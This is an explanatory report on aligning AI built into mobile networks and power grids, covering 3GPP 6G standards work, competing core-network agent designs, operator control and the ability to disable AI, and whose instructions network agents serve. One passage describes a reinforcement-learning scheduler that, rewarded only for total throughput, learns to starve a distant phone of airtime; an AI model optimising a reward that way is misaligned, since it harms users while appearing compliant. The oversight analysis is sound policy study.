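# Aligning AI built into telecom networks and power grids: who directs it, who audits it and who can switch it off

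## What does it mean for AI to be part of infrastructure?

Governments class mobile phone networks and electricity grids as critical infrastructure because many other services stop working when they fail. The companies that run them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work. On a mobile network, AI can predict how a radio signal will travel, share out airtime among phones or flag a failing mast. On a power grid, it can plan maintenance or balance load within milliseconds. So far, engineers have mostly added these tools to networks designed without them. The designers of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, intend to include AI from the start, and the industry calls the result an "AI-native" network. The ITU's *Study of concepts, characteristics and definitions of artificial intelligence native telecommunication networks* (2025), from a focus group at the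 United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports no consensus on the term's scope and proposes defining it as a network with AI as "a core component".

Most research on keeping AI under human direction has dealt with chatbots and assistants, each sold by one company and used by one person. AI inside a network can serve millions of people at once. Most of them don't know it is there, and the company that built it may have no dealings with any of them. Whose instructions the AI should follow, who checks its behaviour and who could turn it off depend on how deeply it is built into the network and whose equipment relies on it.

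### Alignment and principals

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits intended by the people it should answer to. A principal is a person or organization that an AI acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The term "principal" comes from economics and law, where a principal (such as an employer) gives a task to an agent (such as an employee) and has to worry whether the agent will do it faithfully.

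Researchers define alignment differently. Many definitions refer to an AI's goals and values, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still cannot tell what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Much research therefore uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition suits network AI fairly well, because an operator can measure how an AI traffic controller behaves without knowing whether it has goals.

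The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment by human intentions, values or norms, but leaves open whose they are. They may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) builds its account on this point. Misalignment can arise because the formal objective misses the real goal, because people cannot see what the system is doing, or because the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the rest. For example, the AI in a base station would be aligned for the operator but not for foreign visitors if it shared out airtime exactly as the operator asked and logged every decision, but gave the visitors the worst call quality.

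LaCroix uses "principals" to include people a system affects as well as those it works for, so those visitors could count as principals. Under the narrower definition above, they are affected people, and someone would have to argue that they should also be principals.

### What a chatbot has that a base station may lack

ChatGPT is a convenient comparison. OpenAI makes it, sells it under its own name and sets usage policies for customers. The person typing a request usually has an account. Each model has a name and a release date. For example, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI can also stop serving a model, because the models run on computers it controls.

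A company in that position can also write down whose instructions count. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for model behaviour, ranks them. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers (OpenAI's word for customers who build on its models), instructions from users, and default guidelines that context alone can override. Text from a web page or a software tool has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026.

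Someone with a complaint about a chatbot can usually find out which company made it, which version was at fault and who could withdraw it, although a product's boundaries can be unclear too. OpenAI acknowledges that when a business uses its model through a programming interface, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, cannot recall the copies.

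### The parts of a mobile network

A phone connects by radio to a base station. The base stations and their control software make up the radio access network. This connects to the core network, the central systems that authenticate devices, set up connections and apply the operator's policies. The core consists of network functions, which are standardised software components with defined inputs and outputs. *The 5G system architecture*, What the Spec's independent guide to the technical documents, describes a network function as "a named list of jobs, not a box". One function tracks where a phone is, another manages its data connection, and another moves the data.

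A telecom operator runs the network and bills subscribers. Vendors supply equipment and software, and an operator commonly buys from several. In electricity, a grid operator runs the network, and vendors play much the same role. Roaming means using a phone on another operator's network, generally abroad. The subscriber's own operator runs the home network, and the operator whose masts the phone is using runs the visited network.

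Mobile network equipment from rival companies works together because it follows shared standards written by the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). 3GPP began in 1998 and brings together seven standards bodies from Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea and North America, though the proposals come from its member companies. It publishes its work in dated packages called Releases. Release 20 contains studies of 6G, and Release 21 will contain the 6G specifications.

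The radio sector of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets the criteria that a technology must meet to qualify as 6G and steers international agreement on spectrum, as the NVIDIA engineer Lin (2025) explains in *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations*. ITU standards, known as Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country's law makes them binding.

A standard leaves many decisions to vendors and operators. It might fix the format in which a phone reports its signal quality, but the vendor decides how a base station uses that report to share out airtime, and its implementation is usually a trade secret. The operator then decides whether to turn the feature on, at which sites and with what settings. Two networks can follow the same standard and still treat the same call quite differently, so nobody can tell from the specification alone how a particular network behaves.

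OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour wanted but not how OpenAI produces it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the specification, trains the model and runs the deployment, whereas in a mobile network different organisations routinely do these three jobs.

### Three depths of embedding

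AI that advises staff has nearly all the usual features of a product. For example, a tool might read thousands of alarms and recommend which site an engineer should look at first, and the engineer can ignore it. A software company sells the tool under contract, the engineer is an identifiable user, and the tool has a version number. If the supplier withdraws it, staff go back to reading alarms themselves. Subscribers feel the results without having any part in buying or using the tool, but the same is true of the operator's other purchases.

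Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that a constant stream of alerts and suggestions can overload the people receiving them, who then respond late or misread what matters. If an engineer approves every suggestion without reading it, an AI tool that was meant only to advise is in effect making the decisions.

**AI inside one vendor's component.** A trained model in a base station's software might decide which phone transmits when. On a power grid, a controller might balance load in milliseconds, a job for which Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation, within safety limits, because people are physically too slow. Nobody types a request, so there is no identifiable user to accept terms of use. The vendor is still a named developer, and there is still a version number, though it belongs to the component's software and only the operator is likely to see it.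 Withdrawing the model is harder, because the vendor cannot just stop serving a model that is already running in someone else's base station. The vendor has to ship an update, or the operator has to switch the model off, if the vendor provided a way to do that.

Some features are borderline cases. In Release 19, 3GPP specified signalling for AI that helps aim radio beams, locate devices and predict radio conditions. The phone and the network exchange standard messages about these functions but do not need matching models.

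**Some AI is a component that other companies' equipment depends on.** The clearest example is AI that compresses the reports phones send about their radio signal. A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone if it knows how the signal changes on the way. The phone measures these changes and sends back the measurements, known as channel state information (CSI). They are bulky, so the phone has to compress them. In 5G it does this with a codebook, a set of patterns that the standard fixes in advance. With AI, an encoder in the phone compresses the measurements and a decoder in the base station reconstructs them, a pair that engineers call a two-sided model. Neither half is useful without the other, and they may come from competing companies.

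3GPP has moved slowly on this, for understandable reasons. It studied the technique in Release 18, and *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) describes how training across vendors introduced enough complexity that the study continued into Release 19. By June 2025, according to *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025), 3GPP had approved a work item to standardise it in Release 20. (A work item is a decision to write a specification. The finished specification comes later.)

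Lin lists three ways for rival companies to build encoders and decoders that work together. The standard can contain a complete reference model, fix the structure of the encoder and let companies exchange the trained parameters, or fix the format of a dataset that they exchange. If 3GPP supplies a reference model, a vendor holds that model fixed and trains its own encoder or decoder against it, as *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) describes. An identifier then helps the phone and base station pair an encoder with a suitable decoder.

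That identifier is roughly the closest thing the system has to a version number, and it refers to a match between two companies' models. No single company built the system whose behaviour matters, so it has no single developer to name either. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* also reports that a network vendor can train one decoder to work with several encoders without access to the phone-side models. This is good for competition because phone companies can keep their models secret, but it leaves the decoder's maker relying on software it cannot inspect. If a phone company withdrew its encoder, the base station would have nothing to decode, so both ends would need to be able to fall back to conventional, rule-based operation.

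| What a product has | AI that advises staff | AI inside one vendor's component | AI that other companies' equipment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named developer | Yes | Yes, the vendor | Several, none responsible for the whole |
| Terms of use | Contract with the operator | Supply contract only | A shared standard and separate supply contracts |
| Identifiable user | A member of staff | None | None |
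| Version number | Yes | Within the component's software version | A pairing of two models |
| Provider who can withdraw it | Yes | Only through an update or the operator's switch | None, without affecting another company's equipment |

Some engineers doubt that compression needs trained models. *Study on Downlink CSI compression* (2025) favours principal component analysis, an older statistical method that calculates a new compression for each report. With this method, competitors have no trained models to match, or to retrain when radio conditions differ from those in the training data. So for this job at least, it seems the industry could avoid the deepest kind of embedding.

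### One video call, from home network to visited network

A passenger on a train approaching a border might tell her phone, "Keep my video call steady." The telecom industry calls such a request an intent, meaning that it states the result wanted and leaves the network to work out the steps. The ITU's *Vocabulary for Artificial Intelligence Native for Telecommunication Networks* (2025) gives a larger-scale example, a fast and responsive connection for a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a particular area. Ordinary 5G networks don't take spoken requests of this kind, but some proposals for 6G would have AI agents handle them. The call would still pass through much the same organisations.

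1. On the phone, the video-call company's app lowers the picture quality when the link weakens. The phone maker and the supplier of the operating system decide how much power and processing the app gets. The modem supplier's software measures the radio channel and reports on it.
2. At the home network's base station, a radio vendor's software decides many times a second which phones get airtime. The home operator chooses the settings.
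3. In the home core network, a core vendor's software checks the phone's identity and looks up the subscription. The home operator's policy fixes what treatment that subscription buys.
4. The train crosses the border and the phone finds a new mast. The visited operator now has to ask the home operator who this subscriber is, often through an interconnection carrier that passes messages between networks. A roaming agreement between the two operators sets the commercial terms.
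5. In the visited core network, another vendor's software takes over part of the work. 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards* shows the split for the case where data goes straight out to the internet from the visited country. The home network still supplies the subscription details, the authentication and the policies for that device. The visited network controls access, follows the phone as it moves and manages the data session.
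6. At the visited base station, a radio vendor's software again shares out the airtime, this time under the visited operator's priorities.

That makes up to eleven organisations, or fewer where one vendor supplies several parts, not counting those at the friend's end. 3GPP and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, also shape the call through their specifications. The GSMA's *NG.113 v7.0* sets out how 5G networks interconnect when subscribers roam.

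How the two networks divide policy decisions also varies. For rules on access and movement, the visited network selects its own policy function and may connect it to one in the home network, according to What the Spec's *What the system does*. The data can also go back through the home network before it reaches the internet, so that both operators' equipment handles every frame of the call. If the picture freezes a minute after the border, the cause may lie in the visited operator's settings, although the passenger's contract is with her home operator, and possibly neither company can inspect the code in her modem.

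## Where does AI sit in a mobile network, and what do the standards fix?

5G networks already have standard places for AI, both in the core network and on the radio link between phone and base station. In the core, the network data analytics function collects measurements from other functions and returns statistics and forecasts, such as how busy part of the network will be in an hour or where a phone is likely to go next. The function that requested the forecast then acts on it under its own rules. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3GPP has been extending this service since Release 15, the first 5G release.

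3GPP's first uses for AI on the radio link were beam selection, positioning and channel feedback. A base station can aim its signal in many directions, and trying them all uses up airtime, so a model can predict the best beam from measurements of a few. For positioning, a model estimates where a phone is from how signals bounce around it. For channel feedback, a model can compress the phone's report on the radio channel, or predict how the channel will have changed by the time the base station uses the report.

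*Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (Lin, 2026) outlines how Release 19 signalling works for the first two uses and for channel forecasts. The phone reports which AI features it supports, and the network configures one. The phone then reports whether that feature suits current conditions, and the network activates and monitors it. The standard fixes the meaning of whatever each model sends to the other end of the link.

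3GPP's working groups added these features separately, each with its own understanding of AI. According to Ngo and colleagues, the results were inconsistent enough that 3GPP began aligning terms and evaluation methods in a separate report, TR 22.850, which was still a draft in June 2026.

### Why compression ties two vendors together

Compression is harder to standardise because the model has to be split across the link. The numbers below are illustrative, but the steps are typical.

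1. The base station transmits reference signals, which are patterns the phone knows in advance, from each of its antenna ports.
2. The phone compares what arrives with what it expected, and works out which combination of signals across the ports would reach it best. With 32 ports and a radio band cut into 13 slices, the answer is 32 × 13 = 416 pairs of numbers, or 832 numbers in all.
3. The encoder, a neural network in the phone, turns the 832 numbers into a short string of perhaps 100 bits.
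4. The phone transmits the string.
5. The decoder, a neural network in the base station, turns the string back into an estimate of the 832 numbers. The base station uses the estimate to aim its signal.

If v is the phone's numbers, E the encoder and D the decoder, the base station reconstructs v̂ = D(E(v)). Engineers commonly score the reconstruction by squared cosine similarity, |v·v̂|² / (‖v‖²‖v̂‖²), which is 1 when v̂ points in the same direction as v and 0 when it is perpendicular to v. Training adjusts E and D together to raise the average score over many recorded channels.

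The encoder and decoder learn their own code during this training, which doesn't fix the meaning of any bit in advance. Another pair trained on the same data from a different random starting point will generally learn a different code. One company's encoder can therefore send bits that another company's decoder can't interpret, even though each works very well with the counterpart it was trained with. 5G's codebook avoids this problem because any base station can look up what the bits mean.

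If four modem makers each pair their encoder with the decoders of five base station vendors, there are 20 combinations to train and test, and retraining one encoder means testing five of them again. If all nine companies test against a common reference model instead, they need only nine tests, but 3GPP has to agree on the model.

The phone and the base station must cooperate even to measure the error, because the phone has the original numbers and the base station has the reconstruction. One of them has to use airtime to send its half to the other before the score can be calculated. Lin proposes that each side assess its own component, and that the base station judge the pair by combining the phone's status reports with its own observations. When the signal is misdirected, the modem maker can blame the decoder and the network vendor can blame the encoder, but both could also be working as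 designed in a place unlike any in the training data.

Release 20 includes trials of training across vendors. Ngo and colleagues take these trials as a sign that standard procedures don't yet guarantee that one vendor's encoder works with another's decoder. They also describe a proposal that reportedly cuts feedback more than five-fold using a decoder on the network side, without requiring a standard encoder across vendors. As of 30 June 2026, the proposal was an individual contribution that 3GPP had not agreed to.

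### The 6G core study

In the 5G core, AI mostly supplies forecasts to other software. For 6G, 3GPP is considering AI that would receive a request and choose the network functions to fulfil it.

The study, TR 23.801-01, is a technical report by SA2, the 3GPP working group responsible for system architecture. 3GPP still listed it as a draft in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft* (2026). SA2 plans to finish it in March 2027. The report divides the design into 24 key issues, and Key Issue 18 is about using AI in the core.

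*6G Progress Report* (Kheirkhah, 2026), written for the GSMA, reproduces the nine points that SA2 is studying under this heading. The longest concerns how AI could fulfil requests from phones and applications, with or without an intent, by combining parts of standard procedures. It also covers what limits to put on the wording of intents so that different vendors' AI interprets them the same way. Several other points cover topics such as training models, learning from the results of earlier actions, using AI services from other functions or outside companies, and working with 5G.

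SA2 is studying three questions that are especially important for oversight: how to monitor the performance of every AI-capable part of the core, how an operator could set the AI's level of autonomy (including using no AI at all), and how a network that uses AI could serve a visitor whose home network doesn't.

In autumn 2025, a 3GPP working draft proposed AI that acts autonomously "in a controlled and explainable manner". The nine points keep the operator's control but don't mention explanations. The draft was full of open questions, so the omission doesn't prove that anyone opposed explainability. Still, a vendor could satisfy all nine points with AI whose performance the operator can measure but whose decisions nobody can explain.

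### Three places to put the AI

In February 2026, SA2 had 48 contributions on Key Issue 18. By April it had grouped the proposals into 22 "solution variants", on topics ranging from how to word an intent to how to share training between networks. SA2 approved the grouping as a basis for study, without preferring any variant. Three of the variants concern where the AI that handles intents should sit.

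The least conspicuous option is to put AI inside existing network functions. The function that manages data connections, for example, would itself interpret intents about connections. A second option is to create new core functions for AI agents, which are software that works towards a goal on someone's behalf. These agents would use the other functions as tools. The third option is to put the agents in a separate AI domain, outside the conventional core.

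Kheirkhah's report links the April proposals to companies. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* lists the supporters of two of the options at SA2's May meeting, which approved both for further study.

| Design | Proposals in April 2026 | Companies in April | ABI Research's list for May |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inside existing functions | 9 | IPLOOK, InterDigital, Tejas Networks, LG Electronics, Futurewei, Lenovo, NVIDIA, Ofinno | None given |
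| Agents as new core functions | 29 | Huawei, China Mobile, ZTE, NTT DOCOMO, Samsung with AT&T, Google, Nokia, Ericsson and many others | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, ZTE, CATT, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, HONOR, Futurewei, ETRI, LG Uplus, SK Telecom, IIT Bombay |
| Separate AI domain | 3 | Nokia; Qualcomm; Ericsson with T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom | Apple, AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, Google, Nokia, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, SK Telecom, SoftBank, T-Mobile USA, Verizon |

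ABI Research interprets this as a split between East and West. In its account, the mostly Chinese group wants a substantially new core, while the mostly Western group wants to upgrade the 5G core gradually and keep its existing functions predictable. SK Telecom supports both.

In the April mapping, all three proposals for a separate domain also count among the 29 for new functions, because a separate domain needs new functions to put in it. Google and NVIDIA were on the list for the separate domain in May but not in April. In February, AT&T joined Ericsson, T-Mobile USA and Verizon in proposing to keep AI outside the core, with no further work under Key Issue 18. In April it made a proposal with Samsung that the mapping lists under new functions, though Brown and Brown (2026), in *AI Native 6G System Architecture*, classify it as AI inside existing functions. By May AT&T supported the separate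 domain. A company's name on one of these lists is therefore a fairly weak guide to what it will vote for or build.

The separation may also be less strict than it sounds. ABI Research says it is meant to keep the existing functions "deterministic and AI-free". But in Brown and Brown's comparison, Nokia's version optionally allows agents inside those functions, and the proposal from Ericsson, T-Mobile USA and Deutsche Telekom combines an optional AI domain with AI-enabled versions of 5G functions. An operator that switched off the AI domain in such a network would still have AI in its core.

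Brown and Brown, analysts at the research firm Omdia, expect most early 6G networks, from about 2029 to 2031, to use an evolved 5G core with a distinct AI domain. They see the attraction of an entirely new core designed around AI, and compare adapting a 5G core to building an electric car on a chassis made for a petrol engine. But they think 2030 is too soon for operators to risk the reliability of equipment that everything else depends on.

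### One request in two designs

Suppose the passenger's request to keep her video call steady reaches a 6G core. 3GPP's *KI#18* (2026), a draft summary of the February contributions, has enough detail to trace the request through two proposed designs. Huawei proposed agents as new core functions, and Qualcomm proposed a separate domain. 3GPP has adopted neither design.

In Huawei's design, the phone's operating system converts her words into a partly structured message, with fields such as a goal and conditions. It sends the message over the control channel that phones use to register with the network. An agent in the core checks the message against the operator's policies, her subscription and the available resources. If the message is ambiguous, the agent can request clarification from the phone.

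The agent then plans a series of steps. Network functions provide tools, each with a standard description that includes its purpose, inputs and outputs, and the conditions that must hold before and after its use. The agent might pick one tool to reserve capacity for the call and another to change its route, or pass part of the job to a specialised agent. It checks the results and revises the plan if the picture still freezes.

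In Qualcomm's design, the phone first discovers which "skills" the network offers, then sends its request as ordinary data rather than over the control channel. An agent in the AI domain interprets the request and plans the work. The agent can't communicate directly with conventional network functions, so it sends instructions to a tool adapter, which translates them from an AI protocol into the service requests that core functions already exchange. The session function receives a normal request to change how a call is treated and processes it as usual.

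The passenger would probably notice no difference, but the operator would. Qualcomm's adapter is a natural place to record and check everything the agent asks of the conventional core. Huawei's agent calls the functions directly, so the operator would have to collect the same record from the agent or from each function it used. (Either record would show what the agent did, but not why.)

Huawei's design also depends more on its agent than Qualcomm's does. Huawei's agent handles all requests from phones, including those without an intent. Qualcomm's handles only requests with an intent, and conventional functions handle the rest. If Qualcomm's AI domain failed, the passenger would lose the special treatment of her call but could presumably still make it. If Huawei's agent failed, the operator would need another route for every request. ABI Research reports that participants at the May meeting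 agreed on operator control over the AI in either design, including the ability to disable it, but disabling it would be a much bigger step in Huawei's design than in Qualcomm's.

Neither design makes clear what happens after the train crosses the border. The February summary proposed postponing work on roaming until the main architecture had progressed. In April, only seven proposals covered roaming with intents, compared with 29 for the agents. SA2 was still considering whether the home or the visited network should process the request. If the visited network used a different design, or no AI, it might be unable to act on the passenger's intent.

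### The choice was still open in October

In August 2026, Brown and Brown expected 3GPP to make critical decisions on the 6G architecture at its September plenary meetings. On 20 October, *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) reported that 3GPP had not yet decided how AI would fit into the core and was still studying AI inside network functions, a separate AI domain and a more agent-based architecture.

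ABI Research thinks 3GPP will most likely specify both options that advanced in May and leave the choice to operators and vendors. 3GPP would avoid a fight, but auditors would have to understand two kinds of core, and roaming agreements would have to work across both. The analyst Téral sees a risk that disputes over spectrum and AI will fragment the standards, as Tomás reports in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* (2026).

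Part of the design may come from outside 3GPP. Agents need a common protocol to communicate with each other and with tools, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is considering work on one. *6G progress on multi agent collaboration*, a set of slides by Liang and Yu from ZTE and China Telecom, gives early 2027 as the date for deciding whether 3GPP will refer to IETF agent protocols, and the third quarter of 2027 for deciding how.

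The radio plenary also divided responsibility for AI on the radio link among working groups, according to Ofinno, a company that contributes to 3GPP. One group leads on predicting radio measurements, another on predicting when a phone will change cells, and a third on AI that manages radio resources.

### 3GPP specifies the machinery around the model

Whichever core design prevails, one decision about scope already limits what the specifications can say about an AI's behaviour. 3GPP does not standardise the AI models themselves. Ngo and colleagues list what it works on instead, all of it still in draft for 6G as of June 2026:

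- **Data collection** covers the measurements that phones and network equipment gather for training and monitoring.
- **Model transfer and delivery** covers moving a trained model to the equipment that will run it.
- **Life-cycle management** covers a model's history from training to retirement. 5G already has a specification for this, TS 28.105, with functions for training, testing, deploying, monitoring, updating and withdrawing models.
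- **Performance monitoring** covers checking whether a model still does its job well enough.
- **Operator control** covers the settings that decide whether and how the network uses AI.

3GPP has mostly good reasons not to standardize the models themselves. AI methods change quickly, and 3GPP plans to complete the first 6G protocols in December 2028, for launch around 2030. A model written into those specifications could be obsolete before anyone used it. Models also need to suit local conditions, so one that works in a dense city may do badly in open country. Vendors also compete on the quality of their algorithms, and Lin argues that prescribing model designs, training methods or weights would hold back innovation. Lin's employer, NVIDIA, has a commercial interest in leaving these choices to vendors, but 3GPP has long treated conventional algorithms the same way.

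Ngo and colleagues consider the approach a gamble that has not yet succeeded. They see testability across vendors as a recurring criterion for what 3GPP accepts, and proprietary models, especially two-sided ones, are hard to test this way.

Lin's proposal for 6G, which 3GPP has not adopted, shows how little of an AI might be visible from outside. Phones and base stations constantly exchange reference signals, and a neural receiver may need fewer of them, which frees airtime for data. To use the reduced pattern safely, the two ends must signal when it applies. In Lin's example, this takes one bit to select the pattern, one bit for the phone to confirm that it is still valid or request a return to the normal one, and two optional bits for the phone's confidence. These four bits are enough for the equipment to work together, but they carry no information about how the model was trained or where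 it tends to fail.

Release 19 has no general definition of confidence that holds across vendors, so one company's "90% confident" may be another's "70%". Lin would require the confidence bits to have the same testable meaning whichever model produced them. Predictions that phones reported with 90% confidence would have to come true about nine times in ten, which an outsider could check without seeing the model.

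The identifiers are less helpful to an auditor. In Lin's scheme, an identifier and version number describe the behaviour visible to the other end of the link and needn't refer to a particular model. A vendor could therefore retrain a model and keep the same version number, as long as the phone and base station still worked together in the same way.

The largest gap is in AI that needs no special messages. Lin's example is a base station that shares out airtime using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The phone needs to know only when to transmit and receive, so 3GPP has no interoperability reason to specify anything about the model. But the reward determines who gets good service. Suppose one phone near the mast could receive 100 megabits per second if it had all the airtime, and another at the edge of the cell could receive 10. Splitting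 the airtime equally gives them 50 and 5, a total of 55. Giving it all to the nearer phone gives 100 and 0. A model rewarded only for total data will learn to give the distant phone no airtime, and every message it sends can still comply with the standard.

Vendors kept their scheduling methods secret before they used AI, so the lack of a 3GPP rule on this is not new. But vendors now know less about how their own schedulers behave. An engineer could read a conventional scheduling formula and tell the operator which phones it favoured. With a trained model, the engineer knows the reward but has to run tests to find out what the model learned from it. Publishing the model's weights in a standard wouldn't fix this, because reading the weights wouldn't show which phones the model favours. A requirement to report how service varies between groups of users might help more, and it would fit within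 performance monitoring.

3GPP may also have to make exceptions. A reference model for channel compression would be one, and an AI-based speech codec could be another. In June 2026 a 3GPP plenary approved work on such a codec, which compresses a voice into very few bits for calls over satellite. Like channel compression, a codec needs matching software at both ends, so it is hard to see how 3GPP could specify one without fixing at least part of the model. According to What the Spec's *What SA#112 decided*, the difficult part was the training data. The meeting left that undecided and referred the question of 3GPP's involvement, along with the legal requirements, to a higher body.

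### Agents already at work

The core agents in Key Issue 18 are designs for networks that don't exist yet. Most of the agents that operators are now adding to 5G networks work in network operations, alongside the staff and software that monitor the network, diagnose faults and change settings. Operators can introduce these agents without waiting for 3GPP.

Saunders (2026) writes in *Network agents are “ready” for commercial use, but are telcos?* that AI agents are moving from research to implementation, though the title raises doubt about whether operators are ready. Brown and Brown report that leading operators are already building a layer of agents to manage their networks, and that Amdocs and Netcracker sell platforms for this. They don't name the operators or say what the agents may change without a person's approval. Those permissions matter because an agent limited to reading alarms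 can only advise, but one that can alter a base station's settings unattended has more practical power over subscribers than most of the AI that 3GPP has standardised so far.

A GSMA white paper, which Kheirkhah summarises, found that most existing AI agents were designed for general-purpose software and fall short in telecom networks on real-time operation, reliability, security and coordination at scale. It also found that agents from different vendors don't work together well. In August 2026, the operators' alliance NGMN called for wider industry alignment before large-scale deployment (Lagonsin, 2026, *NGMN says Agentic AI needs alignment for mobile networks*).

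Some tools for tracking these agents are also being developed outside 3GPP. The TM Forum, an industry association, has published a design for AI-based operations software with a register of agents and high-risk uses, a gateway for audits and automatic limits, and a log that nobody can alter. ABI Research advises operators to demand audit trails and human override from their vendors whichever core design wins. For now, an operator's purchasing contracts may therefore do more than any 3GPP specification to determine how a live agent behaves.

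## Whose instructions should the AI follow?

TR 22.870, 3GPP's study of the services 6G should offer, defines an AI agent as an automated, intelligent entity that achieves a goal "on behalf of another entity", autonomously or not. The definition doesn't limit who the other entity can be. When the passenger on the train asks for a steady video call, the agent that handles her request could be acting for her, for the operator she pays, for the operator whose masts she is using or for the company that makes the app. Whom the agent acts for usually makes no difference, because they all want the call to work, but it matters when the cell is full and a steadier call for her means less airtime for somebody else.

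Agents will often work across company boundaries. Liang and Yu count 62 AI use cases in the study, more than 25 of them about agents. In over 80% of the agent cases, messages pass between domains such as a phone, an operator's core network and an outside company's servers. These agents will regularly receive requests from software that someone else controls.

### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Why the AI might follow its instructions | Where the claim is weak |
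|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Pays for the service and knows what result she wants | Shares the cell with many other people |
| Application provider | Knows what its app needs, and may pay the operator for it | Gains when its traffic gets priority over a rival's |
| Home operator | Holds the subscriber's contract and answers to her for the service | Doesn't control the masts when she roams |
| Visited operator | Runs the equipment and has to keep it working for everyone nearby | Has no contract with the visitor |
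| Vendor | Built the component and knows its safe limits | Has no relationship with the people it serves |
| Model developer | Trained the model and may know best how it fails | May not know which networks use it |
| The state | Has legal authority, and can protect people who have no contract | Acts slowly, through general rules, within its own borders |

Some of these are claims to set limits, not to choose goals. A vendor can reasonably insist that its controller never drives a transmitter beyond its rated power, but that gives the vendor no right to decide which phones get good service. Vendors still have some influence over that decision, because an operator may keep the default settings.

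The state mostly sets limits too, though it sometimes gives direct orders. Police or intelligence services with legal authority can require an operator to hand over a person's communications, which the industry calls lawful interception. In April, *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) presented a 3GPP work plan that includes a study of lawful interception for 6G, due in December 2027. An AI that helped carry out such an order would act against the wishes of the subscriber it normally serves, without her knowledge.

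### What the draft requirements settle

3GPP approved TR 22.870 in March 2026. According to Kheirkhah, it runs to 585 pages and covers 212 use cases. The study is finished, but its contents bind nobody. Its cover note, 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026), describes them as "potential requirements". 3GPP plans to finish the actual service requirements for Release 21 in March 2027. In July, *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026) reported that the specification for these requirements, TS 22.270, was an unpublished working draft with six functional requirements for AI still under discussion.

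3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026) contains the fullest version of the AI requirements. It proposed changes to the draft report in February, a month before approval. Nearly all of its 43 requirements start with a condition. The longest common form is "subject to operator's policy, regulatory requirements and subscriber permission", but many requirements have a shorter one.

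| Conditions attached | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy, regulation and subscriber permission | 17 | An outside company's agent asks for a network service |
| Operator's policy and subscriber permission | 7 | An AI answers calls for a subscriber who is busy |
| Operator's policy and regulation | 6 | The network uses an outside company's capabilities to fulfil a request |
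| Operator's policy alone | 11 | AI helps the network save energy |
| None | 2 | The network links the source of an intent to a subscription |

The operator's policy appears in 41 of the 43 requirements, subscriber permission in 24 and regulation in 23. Vendors and model developers don't appear in the conditions.

The AI may take any action that the operator's policy, the law and the subscriber all allow. If O, R and S are the sets of actions that each allows, the permitted set is O ∩ R ∩ S, which is the same in any order. The usual order, with the operator first and the subscriber last, is therefore not a ranking, and two of the requirements put regulation first. The conditions determine who can forbid an action, but not who chooses among the actions that remain.

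Suppose the network could steady the passenger's call by giving it more airtime, sending it along a less congested route or asking the app to lower the picture quality. The operator's policy allows all three, no law requires or forbids any of them, and the passenger has given permission for AI to handle her requests. The operator will almost certainly decide which is used, because it can write its policy in as much detail as it likes, including a complete order of preference, whereas a subscriber's permission is usually a yes or a no.

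Leaving regulation out of a requirement changes little, because the law applies to the operator whether or not 3GPP mentions it. Leaving out subscriber permission matters more, because the subscriber then has to rely on privacy law or her contract. One requirement would let an outside company use an intent to request a service for a subscriber at a particular time and place, subject only to the operator's policy. A concert promoter could make a seemingly harmless request for better connections for ticket holders, and the requirement wouldn't call for their agreement.

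### The person holding the phone

A subscriber is whoever has the contract with the operator, and isn't always the person using the phone. An employer may be the subscriber for a thousand employees, and a parent for a child.

Many of the companies' original proposals required "user consent". 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on Table 14.1.8-3 3rd party AI Agent* (2026), a January draft, shows the phrase changing to "subscriber permission" as the editors merged overlapping proposals. Where some of the merged texts still had "user preference", the February versions also have "subscriber permission". The drafts don't give a reason. A practical one would be that an operator can look up a permission in a subscription record but generally doesn't know who is holding the phone.

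The difference could matter a lot for AI that learns from behaviour. One of the February requirements would have the network predict a device's behaviour from its history, movements and type, and use the predictions when providing services. If only the subscriber's permission is needed, an employer could agree to this for its whole workforce. Data protection law may give the employees rights, but the 3GPP requirement would not.

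The people at the other end of a call have even less say. TR 22.870 describes an "intelligent communication assistant", an AI in the operator's network that could answer calls for a subscriber and send a record or summary afterwards. A summary is allowed only if the operator's policy permits it and the subscriber agrees. The conditions don't include the caller's permission, although many countries have laws on recording calls.

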